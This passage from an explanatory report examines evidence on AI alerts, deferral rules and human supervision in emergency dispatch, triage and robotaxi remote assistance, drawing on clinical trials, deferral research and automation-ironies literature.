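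The gap between 90.5% for the flagged arrests and 77.5% for all arrests suggests that dispatchers and the model often struggled with the same calls, although the trial's other exclusions may account for some of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers, which can mislead a person too.

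Sensitivity can also be much lower for some groups of callers than it is on average. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023 without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called on the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI for some purpose, though the emergency communications staff who answered the survey wanted it to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

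### What obeying every alert would cost

Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a 2.7% increase from 56,449. In a region of 1.8 million people, that is about three more ambulances a day and one more recognised arrest every nine days.

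The 4,283 false alerts would have led to far fewer extra ambulances, because dispatchers sent a full emergency response to nearly two thirds of those calls anyway. The alerts that would have changed a decision were much less reliable than alerts in general. About 54 of these 1,573 alerts were true (3.4%), so there would be 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised. A dispatcher who has listened to the call and sees no reason for a full response will usually be right to doubt the alert.

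An alert can be worth following even if ignoring it would usually be right. If recognising an arrest raised the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the 54 extra arrests would mean about three more survivors, with roughly 560 ambulance journeys per survivor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often those journeys would delay help for someone else. Following every alert would also have sped up the recognition of other arrests by about 20 seconds, a benefit not included in the count of 54.

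Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the model needs better specificity and that dispatchers need more training and more confidence in it. Responding to an alert could also take fewer resources if the alert prompted the dispatcher to check the patient's breathing again instead of sending a full response. If each check took 10 seconds, checking all 1,573 of these calls would take dispatchers about five minutes per missed arrest among them. The trial did not test this, and a second check would help only if it revealed what the first had missed.

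### Choosing between waiting patients

A model can also help when an ambulance centre has too few ambulances and must decide who gets the next one. One patient will get it whatever the model recommends, so a wrong recommendation does not send an extra vehicle. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this use, known as MADLAD, in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024.

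The trial covered adults whom dispatch nurses had assessed as needing an ambulance, but not urgently. When at least two such patients were waiting and an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected those patients on screen. The model estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes, answers to structured questions, and details such as age. It combined the predicted chances of four outcomes, including abnormal findings when the crew arrived and admission to hospital or death. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient at highest risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. In the other half, it marked no one. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses and chose who would get the ambulance.

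The primary outcome was whether the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to have the highest National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of illness based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Ambulance crews usually took these measurements on arrival. If patients' scores tied, the researchers counted the choice as correct. The analysis included 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients.

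| | Choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Staff without risk scores | 62.5% |
| Staff with risk scores | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool (estimated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The tool therefore nearly doubled the staff's lead over random choice, from 6.8 points to 12.6. The odds of a correct choice rose by a factor of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Staff also seemed to decide faster. The median time from selecting the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the scores and 202 without, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

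Staff chose the tool's highest-risk patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Choosing at random between two or three patients would have matched the tool a little under half the time, so staff without the scores agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. Seeing the scores moved about 27 choices in 100 to the tool's patient and made about 6 more in 100 correct, so accuracy on the changed choices rose by roughly 22 percentage points. In the 19% of situations where staff still rejected the tool's recommendation, following it would have raised accuracy by about 20 points. The recommendations staff rejected were therefore about as good as the ones they accepted, which suggests that staff were poor at telling which to reject.

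The colour showing the tool's confidence should have helped with this, but staff hardly used it. They followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones. The tool's first choice would have been correct 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Spangler and colleagues calculated that following the tool when its confidence was high, and keeping the staff's actual choices otherwise, would have been correct 71.8% of the time. That is almost as good as always following the tool, but staff had seen its recommendations before making those choices, so the figure doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

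The researchers found no significant change in how often staff followed the tool over the trial, which is some evidence against a loss of trust. But they estimated that the odds of staff following it fell by about 2% a month (odds ratio 0.98, p = 0.07). A decline at that rate would halve the odds in about three years, so the trial does not rule out a substantial loss of trust.

The main result is also fragile. The trial stopped before reaching its planned 1,500 situations because one of the researchers needed to include it in a doctoral thesis. The researchers filled in missing vital signs using a procedure that involved random numbers, and changing the seed for those numbers could change whether the result was statistically significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when the screen showed no score. The researchers excluded 350 situations because staff had repeated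 the comparison before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had started in the group without scores. If staff did this mainly when the choice was hard, the group without scores lost hard cases, and the trial understated the tool's benefit.

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch from 2021 to August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. They rate MADLAD as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". Neither trial shows that patients recovered better. MADLAD's primary outcome measures which patient was sickest when the crew arrived. It is unclear whether sending help to that patient first changes what happens to them, especially when all the patients had low priority.

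### A mortality effect that is hard to believe

In a much larger study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) claims a large benefit from AI in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The study covered 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital over 23 days. Nurses sorted 6,000 of them with Infermedica, an AI system that assesses symptoms, and 6,000 with each of two conventional methods, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

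The width of that interval depends mainly on the number of deaths, and it implies roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group. About one Manchester patient in 16 would then have died before leaving the emergency department, even though the study excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica and 35 with Manchester. A wait 20 minutes shorter is very unlikely to have saved more than 200 of 6,000 patients who were stable on arrival.

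The groups also seem to have differed in ways that random allocation should have prevented. Boğa classified patients' risk by a common standard, based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, and 20.0% of the Manchester group fell in the worst category, compared with 9.9% of the Infermedica group. With 6,000 patients in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, or the triage method affected a classification that was supposed to be independent of it.

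Other details are odd too. Boğa describes the study as both randomised and observational, and its ethics approval is dated seven months after data collection ended. Reviewers checked 300 records per group for medical errors, but the results table gives error counts for all 6,000. There were almost as many patients aged 76 to 85 as aged 26 to 35. Satisfaction scores ran only from 8 to 10 for Infermedica, 7 to 9 for the Emergency Severity Index and 6 to 8 for Manchester, and their averages and spread are almost exactly what equal numbers of each score would produce. Boğa warns against firm conclusions about cause and effect, but these problems are more serious than that warning implies, and the study should not count as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

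A broader review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), found more modest results. It pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. When comparing a patient who later had such an outcome with one who did not, the models gave the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. This measure does not depend on how common the outcome is, so a model can score well on it and still produce mostly false alerts. In the review's hypothetical scenarios, whose figures no hospital has observed in practice, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients.

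### Whether alerts help patients with stroke or sepsis

Many of the better trials that follow patients after an alert are about stroke or sepsis. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors can remove it through a tube, usually inserted at the groin. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* describes a 2023 randomised trial in which AI detection of these blockages at four stroke centres cut the time from arrival to groin puncture by 11.2 minutes. The odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

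Time savings can also come from changes other than the alert. *CATalyze-AI* compared 129 stroke patients before two hospitals introduced such software with 136 afterwards. The study's primary outcome, the time from arrival to requesting a transfer, did not change significantly, but the time from arrival to groin puncture fell by 31 minutes. Most of that saving must have come after the request. The software may have helped the receiving hospital prepare, but other improvements could explain the difference, because the study had no comparison group treated without the software during the same period.

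Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually allows more time, and alerts may help more when someone has a specific job to do in response. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which an early warning also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital, out of 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The same review covers a Thai trial in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients receiving antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, which makes an effect on survival less likely.

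The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a system that used a simple rule instead of a learned model. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that a large trial led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia found fewer deaths when ward staff received the alerts. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, planned for 45 wards to switch the alerts on in random order, five at a time. The system notified the nurses and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge the alert. Because the wards switched over gradually from late 2019, the trial partly compares earlier months with later ones, including the covid-19 pandemic, so its result depends on how well the analysis corrected for changes over time.

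Evidence that learned sepsis models reduce mortality is weaker. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a system that monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours. But the study did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have responded faster when sepsis was easier to recognise or the ward was quieter, and either could affect survival.

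False alarms also remain a problem in sepsis care. The same review reports that an older, widely used model from the health-records company Epic caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were true. In a report by Vaidya, Epic replies that critical studies mostly tested its first-generation models. In 2026, Wong tested a new sepsis model across four American health systems and found that it was better at separating patients with and without sepsis, but still had a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

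An alert can help more when it reveals a danger doctors had not suspected. In the randomised trial *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a model read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Among these patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes when doctors received the alert, compared with 2.4% when they did not. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 44% to 99% for the reduction in risk. But high-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, so the alerts seem to have changed treatment, which the Copenhagen warnings mostly failed to do.

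## Deciding which cases go to a person

With advice or alerts, a person still handles every case. Under deferral, the person sees only the cases that the system sends to them. This saves the time they would have spent on the other cases, but they can't correct the model's mistakes in those cases.

The simplest rule, which Chow analysed in 1970, sends a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a set level. A newer approach, called learning to defer, also considers how well the person is likely to do. Engineers train the rule on past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer, so that it reflects where the model and the person each tend to fail. If the model is right on 70% of calls about breathless children, those calls should go to a call-taker who is right on 95% of them, but not to one who is right on 60%.

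### What it costs to ask

A case should go to a person when the expected loss from the model's error is greater than the expected loss from asking. The loss from asking includes the person's time, any harm from the delay, and the person's own errors.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this rule to the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A model uses weather and river-flow data to classify each day's water as safe or too warm, and an expert can review the result. Their illustrative scenario assigns a loss of 100 units to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the expert is always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1% for a "safe" result or 33% for a "too warm" result.

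A model can also avoid the worse error without a person's help if it acts on weaker evidence. Acting on every verdict without review led to a loss of about 2.6 units a day. Chow's rule, which sent 31% of days to a reviewer who was always right, cut the loss to 0.42. Having the model declare a day too warm on weaker evidence cut it to 0.60 with no reviewer, about nine-tenths of the reduction Chow's rule achieved. An ambulance centre could make the same comparison before it passes doubtful calls to staff, since sending ambulances on weaker evidence might do nearly as well. Two versions of learning to defer did worse than either method, although Yu and colleagues tested them in simplified form, on one task and with simulated reviewers.

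Deferral raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. Yu and colleagues' rule selected days for review even when the model's doubts were small, because missing a warm day was a serious error, and the model was right on 93% of those days. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%.

### When the experts are busy

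A person who is already working through a backlog is more expensive to ask. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this in the rule. Their system passes a case on when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M/c

where c is the cost of an error and M is the cost of adding one more case to the experts' queue. M covers the expert's work on the case and all the extra waiting that the case causes, including for cases that arrive later.

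With c = 100 and M = 10, the threshold is 90%. If a backlog raises M to 40, it falls to 60%.

| Model's chance of being right | Expected loss from its error | Short queue (M = 10) | Backlog (M = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | Model decides | Model decides |
| 80% | 20 | Person decides | Model decides |
| 55% | 45 | Person decides | Person decides |

A short queue can raise M this much. Suppose a review takes one minute of an expert's time, worth 5 units, and each minute until the case is settled adds another 5 units of loss. M is then 10 for a case that goes straight to a free expert, and 40 for a case with six others ahead of it, which takes seven minutes to settle. Including the delay that the case causes for later arrivals would raise M further.

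Saketos and colleagues tested the rule with small language models answering maths and medical questions. A question arrived in every round, and the experts had a 35% chance of clearing one from the queue before the next. The researchers measured each method's excess loss compared with an ideal rule that knew the model's true accuracy from the start. In eight of nine tests, methods that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the excess loss of the best method that accounted for it. The exception was a test in which the model was right 95% of the time, so the queue was almost always empty. Keeping the queue short also reduces accuracy. In a separate simulation, when the penalty for each round of waiting was made a hundred times larger, the share of questions passed to experts fell from 50% to 23%, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from 91% to 81%.

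The formula treats all errors as equally serious. When some errors are worse than others, the cases that would gain the most from review should go to the expert first, as Yu and colleagues prove for a reviewer with limited time. A 10% chance of an error that causes a loss of 1,000 units is an expected loss of 100, while a 40% chance of an error that causes a loss of 100 is an expected loss of 40. The first case should therefore take priority, even though the model is more likely to be right about it.

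Saketos and colleagues also assume that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, but emergency calls come in bursts, such as after a train crash. When a burst begins, the queue is still short, so a rule tuned to ordinary days will send too many cases to people and fill the queue just before the calls that most need a person arrive.

### Experts who make mistakes

The formula's most important assumption is that experts are always right. If they are instead right with probability a on every case, the threshold becomes a − M/c. For experts who are right 95% of the time, the two thresholds in the example fall from 90% and 60% to 85% and 55%.

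Experts can also give the wrong answer to the question the system refers to them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 2026 in which a self-driving Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

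An expert's accuracy also changes during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) feed the expert's recent results into the deferral rule, so that it sends the expert fewer cases when they seem to be tiring. This improved on earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. It would be harder to do in an emergency service, which may not learn whether a call-taker was right until the shift is over.

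The handover itself may affect the person's judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. Perhaps they took the abstention as a sign that there was little to find. A service has to measure its staff's accuracy on deferred cases separately, because they may be less accurate on these than on their ordinary work.

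### Learning only from the cases it passes on

Setting a deferral rule requires knowing how often the model is right at each level of confidence. In the set-up that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on the model's answer only when an expert reviews the case, so it gets none on the cases it keeps.

Early good luck is dangerous when a system learns about the model's accuracy only from the cases people review. For example, if answers at one confidence level are right 70% of the time and the threshold is 80%, all of them should go to a person, but there is a 17% chance that the first five are all right. A system that relied on this record would estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, stop passing such cases on, and receive no further evidence that could correct the estimate. Early bad luck does less damage because the system keeps passing cases on, and the reviews soon correct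 the low estimate.

Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with its record. Under their formula, for a run of 100,000 questions, five right answers out of five count as an accuracy of only 6%, and the system would need 63 right answers in a row to reach the 80% threshold. A version that used the plain average did much worse. Over 100 runs of one test, its excess cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, where an error counted as 1, and the runs that passed on the fewest questions generally had the highest costs.

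*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with experts who come and go and whose reliability changes. The system sometimes chooses at random whether to answer or which available expert to ask, so that it keeps learning about all of them. In an emergency, this would mean sometimes making the choice that looks worse, and a service might well refuse to do that. Staff could instead review a random sample of the cases the system handled itself the next day. These reviews take staff time but don't delay ambulances. They are most useful for calls that the system closed without sending anyone, since no crew will report back on those.

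### What happens if nobody answers in time

In the queue described above, each further round of waiting makes the result worse by the same small amount. With a hard deadline, the person's answer is useless once the time has passed, and the result depends on what the system does then.

Whether deferring to a person improves accuracy can depend on what happens when the person misses the deadline. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and a person is right 95% of the time but answers only 80% of cases before the deadline. If unanswered cases count as failures, deferral succeeds in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, 9 points worse than using the model alone. If the model's answer stands unless the person replies, the unanswered cases add 0.20 × 0.85 = 17 points, raising the total to 93%.

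If cases lapse when nobody answers in time, asking this person is worthwhile only if they meet the deadline at least 89.5% of the time. If the model's answer is used instead, asking even a person who usually misses the deadline improves the result slightly, as long as asking has no other drawbacks. This second default is close to a veto window, since the model's choice goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

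The 93% holds only if the late cases are no harder than the others. People probably run out of time more often on difficult cases, which may be difficult for the model too. If the model is right on only half of the late cases, overall accuracy falls to 86%, barely above the 85% the model achieves alone.

The model's most likely answer isn't always the best default, because one kind of error may be much worse than the other. In the earlier example, the wife who collapsed had a 45% chance of cardiac arrest, so the model's most likely answer was that her heart had not stopped. If failing to send help to an arrest counts as 100 units of harm and sending an unnecessary ambulance counts as 5, the expected harm is 45 units for doing nothing and 2.75 for sending an ambulance. The system should therefore send one if the call-taker hasn't answered by the deadline.

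### Robotaxis in a blackout

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how a queue of requests and a poor default for what to do while waiting can make each other worse. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday. Their requests for confirmation spiked, which created a backlog. InsideEVs reports that cars froze while they waited for an answer.

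Stopping is a sensible default for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars stop in an already gridlocked city, they block other traffic and sometimes one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others. That is hard if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Such a team could quickly fall behind. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 140 answers a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask a question every five minutes, 200 requests arrive per minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach the front. These rates are invented, and outsiders can't easily replace them with real ones. Axios' *Senator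 calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The formula of Saketos and colleagues also sends fewer cases to people when the queue is long. Whether Waymo's change is safe depends on how often the confirmation checks had been preventing mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure for that in its account.

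### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Handing a case to a person can waste information that the model has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example, restated here as an emergency call. The right response is one of four, and it depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model can detect from the sound of the call whether the patient's breathing is normal, and the call-taker knows from the patient's history whether a particular drug is dangerous. Each fact rules out two of the four responses. If all four combinations of facts are equally common, the model and the call-taker are each right half the time when deciding alone, and no rule for choosing which of them decides can do better. But if the call-taker tells the model whether the drug is dangerous, the model can pick the right response every time.

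An approach called learning to ask trains one model to work alone and another to use a person's input, along with a rule for when that input is worth requesting. In a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, the benefit depended on what the person supplied. When a simulated doctor gave only a verdict of healthy or unhealthy, combining it with the model's information did no better than ordinary deferral. When the input was instead the share of doctors who saw signs of each of four conditions, accuracy was up to 5 percentage points higher than with deferral.

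The X-ray result is less useful for urgent work than it sounds. The 5-point gain came when the system asked for input on 90% of the images, and the system beat both the doctor and the model alone only when it asked on at least 95%. The richer input also combined the opinions of at least three doctors, while the simple verdict imitated one doctor, so some of the gain probably came from using more doctors' opinions. An emergency service can rarely get three doctors' opinions on almost every case.

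A narrow question can still save time, because a person may be able to answer it in a few seconds but need a minute to judge the whole case. The Waymo car at the school bus sent such a question to a remote assistant, but then acted on the answer. Suppose the car's cameras had indicated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and that remote assistants are right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the car's. Combining the two by the log-odds method described earlier leaves a 17% chance that the signals were active after the assistant's "No". That is far too high to drive past a school bus, so the car should have stayed stopped and sent the question again.

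A person who is often wrong can still be worth asking if the errors are predictable. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system learns to correct each expert's answers. If an ambulance crew always estimates its arrival four minutes too early, for example, the system can add four minutes. On four test datasets, this approach outperformed seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The system has to keep consulting experts at first, because they seem less useful than they are until it learns to correct their errors. It also needs to be given the true outcome every time, which is realistic for arrival times but often not for diagnoses.

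### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. In familiar conditions, that estimate can be good enough. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) describes a system that passed a question to a human expert when a model's reasoning ran unusually long, which it treated as a sign of difficulty. On hard maths problems, this cut one model's error rate from 2.8% to 0.5% and another's from 5.8% to 3%.

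Even outside a crisis, a model's confidence can be much less reliable in one subject than in another. Saketos and colleagues had each language model answer every question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This measure worked well for maths. On medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Both models were small by current standards, and stronger ones would probably do better.

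A crisis often changes the model's input as well. Smoke covers the camera, callers shout over sirens, or a flood makes streets look unlike anything in the training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how degraded images affect a model's confidence by adding simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise to satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 image-recognition networks, each with a simple classifier on top. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Under the heaviest cloud, the classifiers averaged only 15% accuracy and were still overconfident.

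Deferral stopped helping for the same reason. On clear images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. As conditions worsened, this gain disappeared, and for the most overconfident networks it became a loss. A standard correction adjusts confidence to match accuracy on clear images. Under moderate cloud, it left the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 40 percentage points for networks trained on satellite or aerial images. Another method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The damage to the images was artificial, and fully retrained networks might behave differently. But an emergency service that tests its model's confidence only on ordinary days would also miss this kind of failure.

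Training the deferral rule doesn't avoid the problem. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that learned rules performed poorly on blurred and noisy images unlike those in their training data. One of them sometimes deferred fewer cases when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring, although it should have deferred more.

Overconfidence and a backlog are worse together. In the earlier example, an error means a loss of 100 units, and a backlog has lowered the threshold to 60%. If the model reports 92% confidence on every case but is now right only half the time, each of its answers has an expected loss of 50 units, compared with 40 for asking a person. The system should therefore send every case to a person, but it sends none because the reported confidence is above the threshold.

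Yu and colleagues tried a safeguard that compares each day's data with the training data instead of relying on the model's confidence. If the two differ too much, it treats the model as no better than a coin toss. When they moved the salmon model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule, which relies on confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days for review. The safeguard flagged every day at every station, so a person reviewed everything. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, provided that the reviewers were always right and had unlimited time. When reviewers were right 95% of the time and could see only half of the days, its cost was just 5% lower than with no reviewers.

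The safeguard can detect cases that are unfamiliar to the model, but it can't identify which of them most need a person. In a citywide emergency, nearly every case may be unfamiliar, and the experts' queue is already full. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for better signals in a network's internal activity instead of its stated confidence, but they leave that for future work.

People can also decide many cases at once. Waymo paused its service during the blackout and told its cars to pull over and park, which settled thousands of possible questions with one decision. It paused again in November 2026, when several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An ambulance centre can't stop taking calls, but it could temporarily switch to a simpler rule, such as sending an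 ambulance to every unconscious patient without waiting for the model or a reviewer. This would work only if it had enough ambulances.

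## Supervising a machine and taking over from it

Under supervision, the machine handles every case and a person watching it has to recognise when something is wrong, whereas deferral depends on the system to identify the cases it should not handle. The supervisor can veto a single action and leave the machine running, as when a call-taker cancels an ambulance that the software has just assigned. The other option is to take over control, as when a driver brakes hard and the car's driver assistance switches off.

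A veto differs from approval in what happens if the person does nothing. If the software needs the call-taker's approval, the ambulance stays where it is until the call-taker responds, but if the call-taker only has a veto, the ambulance goes. Stopping an action already under way may not undo all its effects. An ambulance that turns back after two minutes may be further from the next patient, and a crew that has launched a missile may have no way to stop it.

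### Why an adequate average is not enough

To intervene, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, all within the veto window. In the earlier example, software assigns an ambulance and the call-taker has 15 seconds to cancel the assignment. Suppose the call-taker is watching the screen in three quarters of cases and is busy with the caller in the rest.

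| Step | Watching the screen (75% of cases) | Busy with the caller (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 9 seconds |
| Understand | 5 | 5 |
| Choose | 2 | 2 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 18 |

The veto comes too late in a quarter of cases, even though the average intervention takes 3 seconds less than the time available. The average, 12 seconds, is also a poor guide to which design changes would prevent these failures. A cancel button that saves one second every time would lower it to 11 seconds and prevent none of them. A sound that cuts the busy call-taker's noticing time from 9 seconds to 5 would lower it by the same amount and prevent them all.

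### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument about why supervisors struggle comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses "irony" for a situation that produces the opposite of what people expected. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. As the machine improves, the operator steps in less often and gets less practice. But when the operator has to step in, it is usually because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which take more skill than average.

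A second irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then tells the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer considers more factors and works faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may be worse at that than the computer. Physicians would face the same difficulty with MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system described earlier, because they would very likely be wrong when they disagreed with it.

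Automatic control can also hide a failure until it is serious. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a controller may pump in more liquid to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the pump reaches full power, and then the level drops quickly. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor their own corrections for anything unusual.

Her argument does not show that better machines cause more accidents overall, because operators may also have to take over less often. Suppose operators have to take over 100 times a year and fail 5% of the time, which makes 5 failures. With a better machine, they have to take over only 10 times a year, but they are out of practice and fail 30% of the time, which makes 3 failures. The better machine would lead to more failures only if the operators failed more than half the time.

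### Awareness, vigilance and skill

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take immediate control of an automated plant starts without that knowledge.

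The evidence from driving is less clear. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not always take over sooner in complex situations or drive better afterwards. Mental load and spare mental capacity seemed to matter more. Perhaps general awareness of the road helps little if the driver has no attention left for the particular hazard.

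Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, says that even highly motivated people cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A driver has more to look at than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply directly to cars.

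The evidence for skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use, is less direct. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. She argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may come to perform like a novice, but these studies compared different people rather than following experts as they lost practice.

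After its Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, the US Army said in a briefing that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The officers who controlled the missiles had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing gave the army's own explanation, not a measurement of skill. It also blamed the choice of training, which a less automated system would not necessarily have changed.

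### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the experimental evidence on takeovers comes from studies of driving. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. With conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car gives a takeover request, usually a sound or a message. Takeover time is the time from this request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

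*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. Comparisons within studies showed what made drivers faster or slower to take over.

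| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

Drivers with more time took longer to take over, partly because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since drivers react fastest when a crash is close. Zhang and colleagues measured only how soon drivers acted, and they point out that some fast responses involved severe braking or steering.

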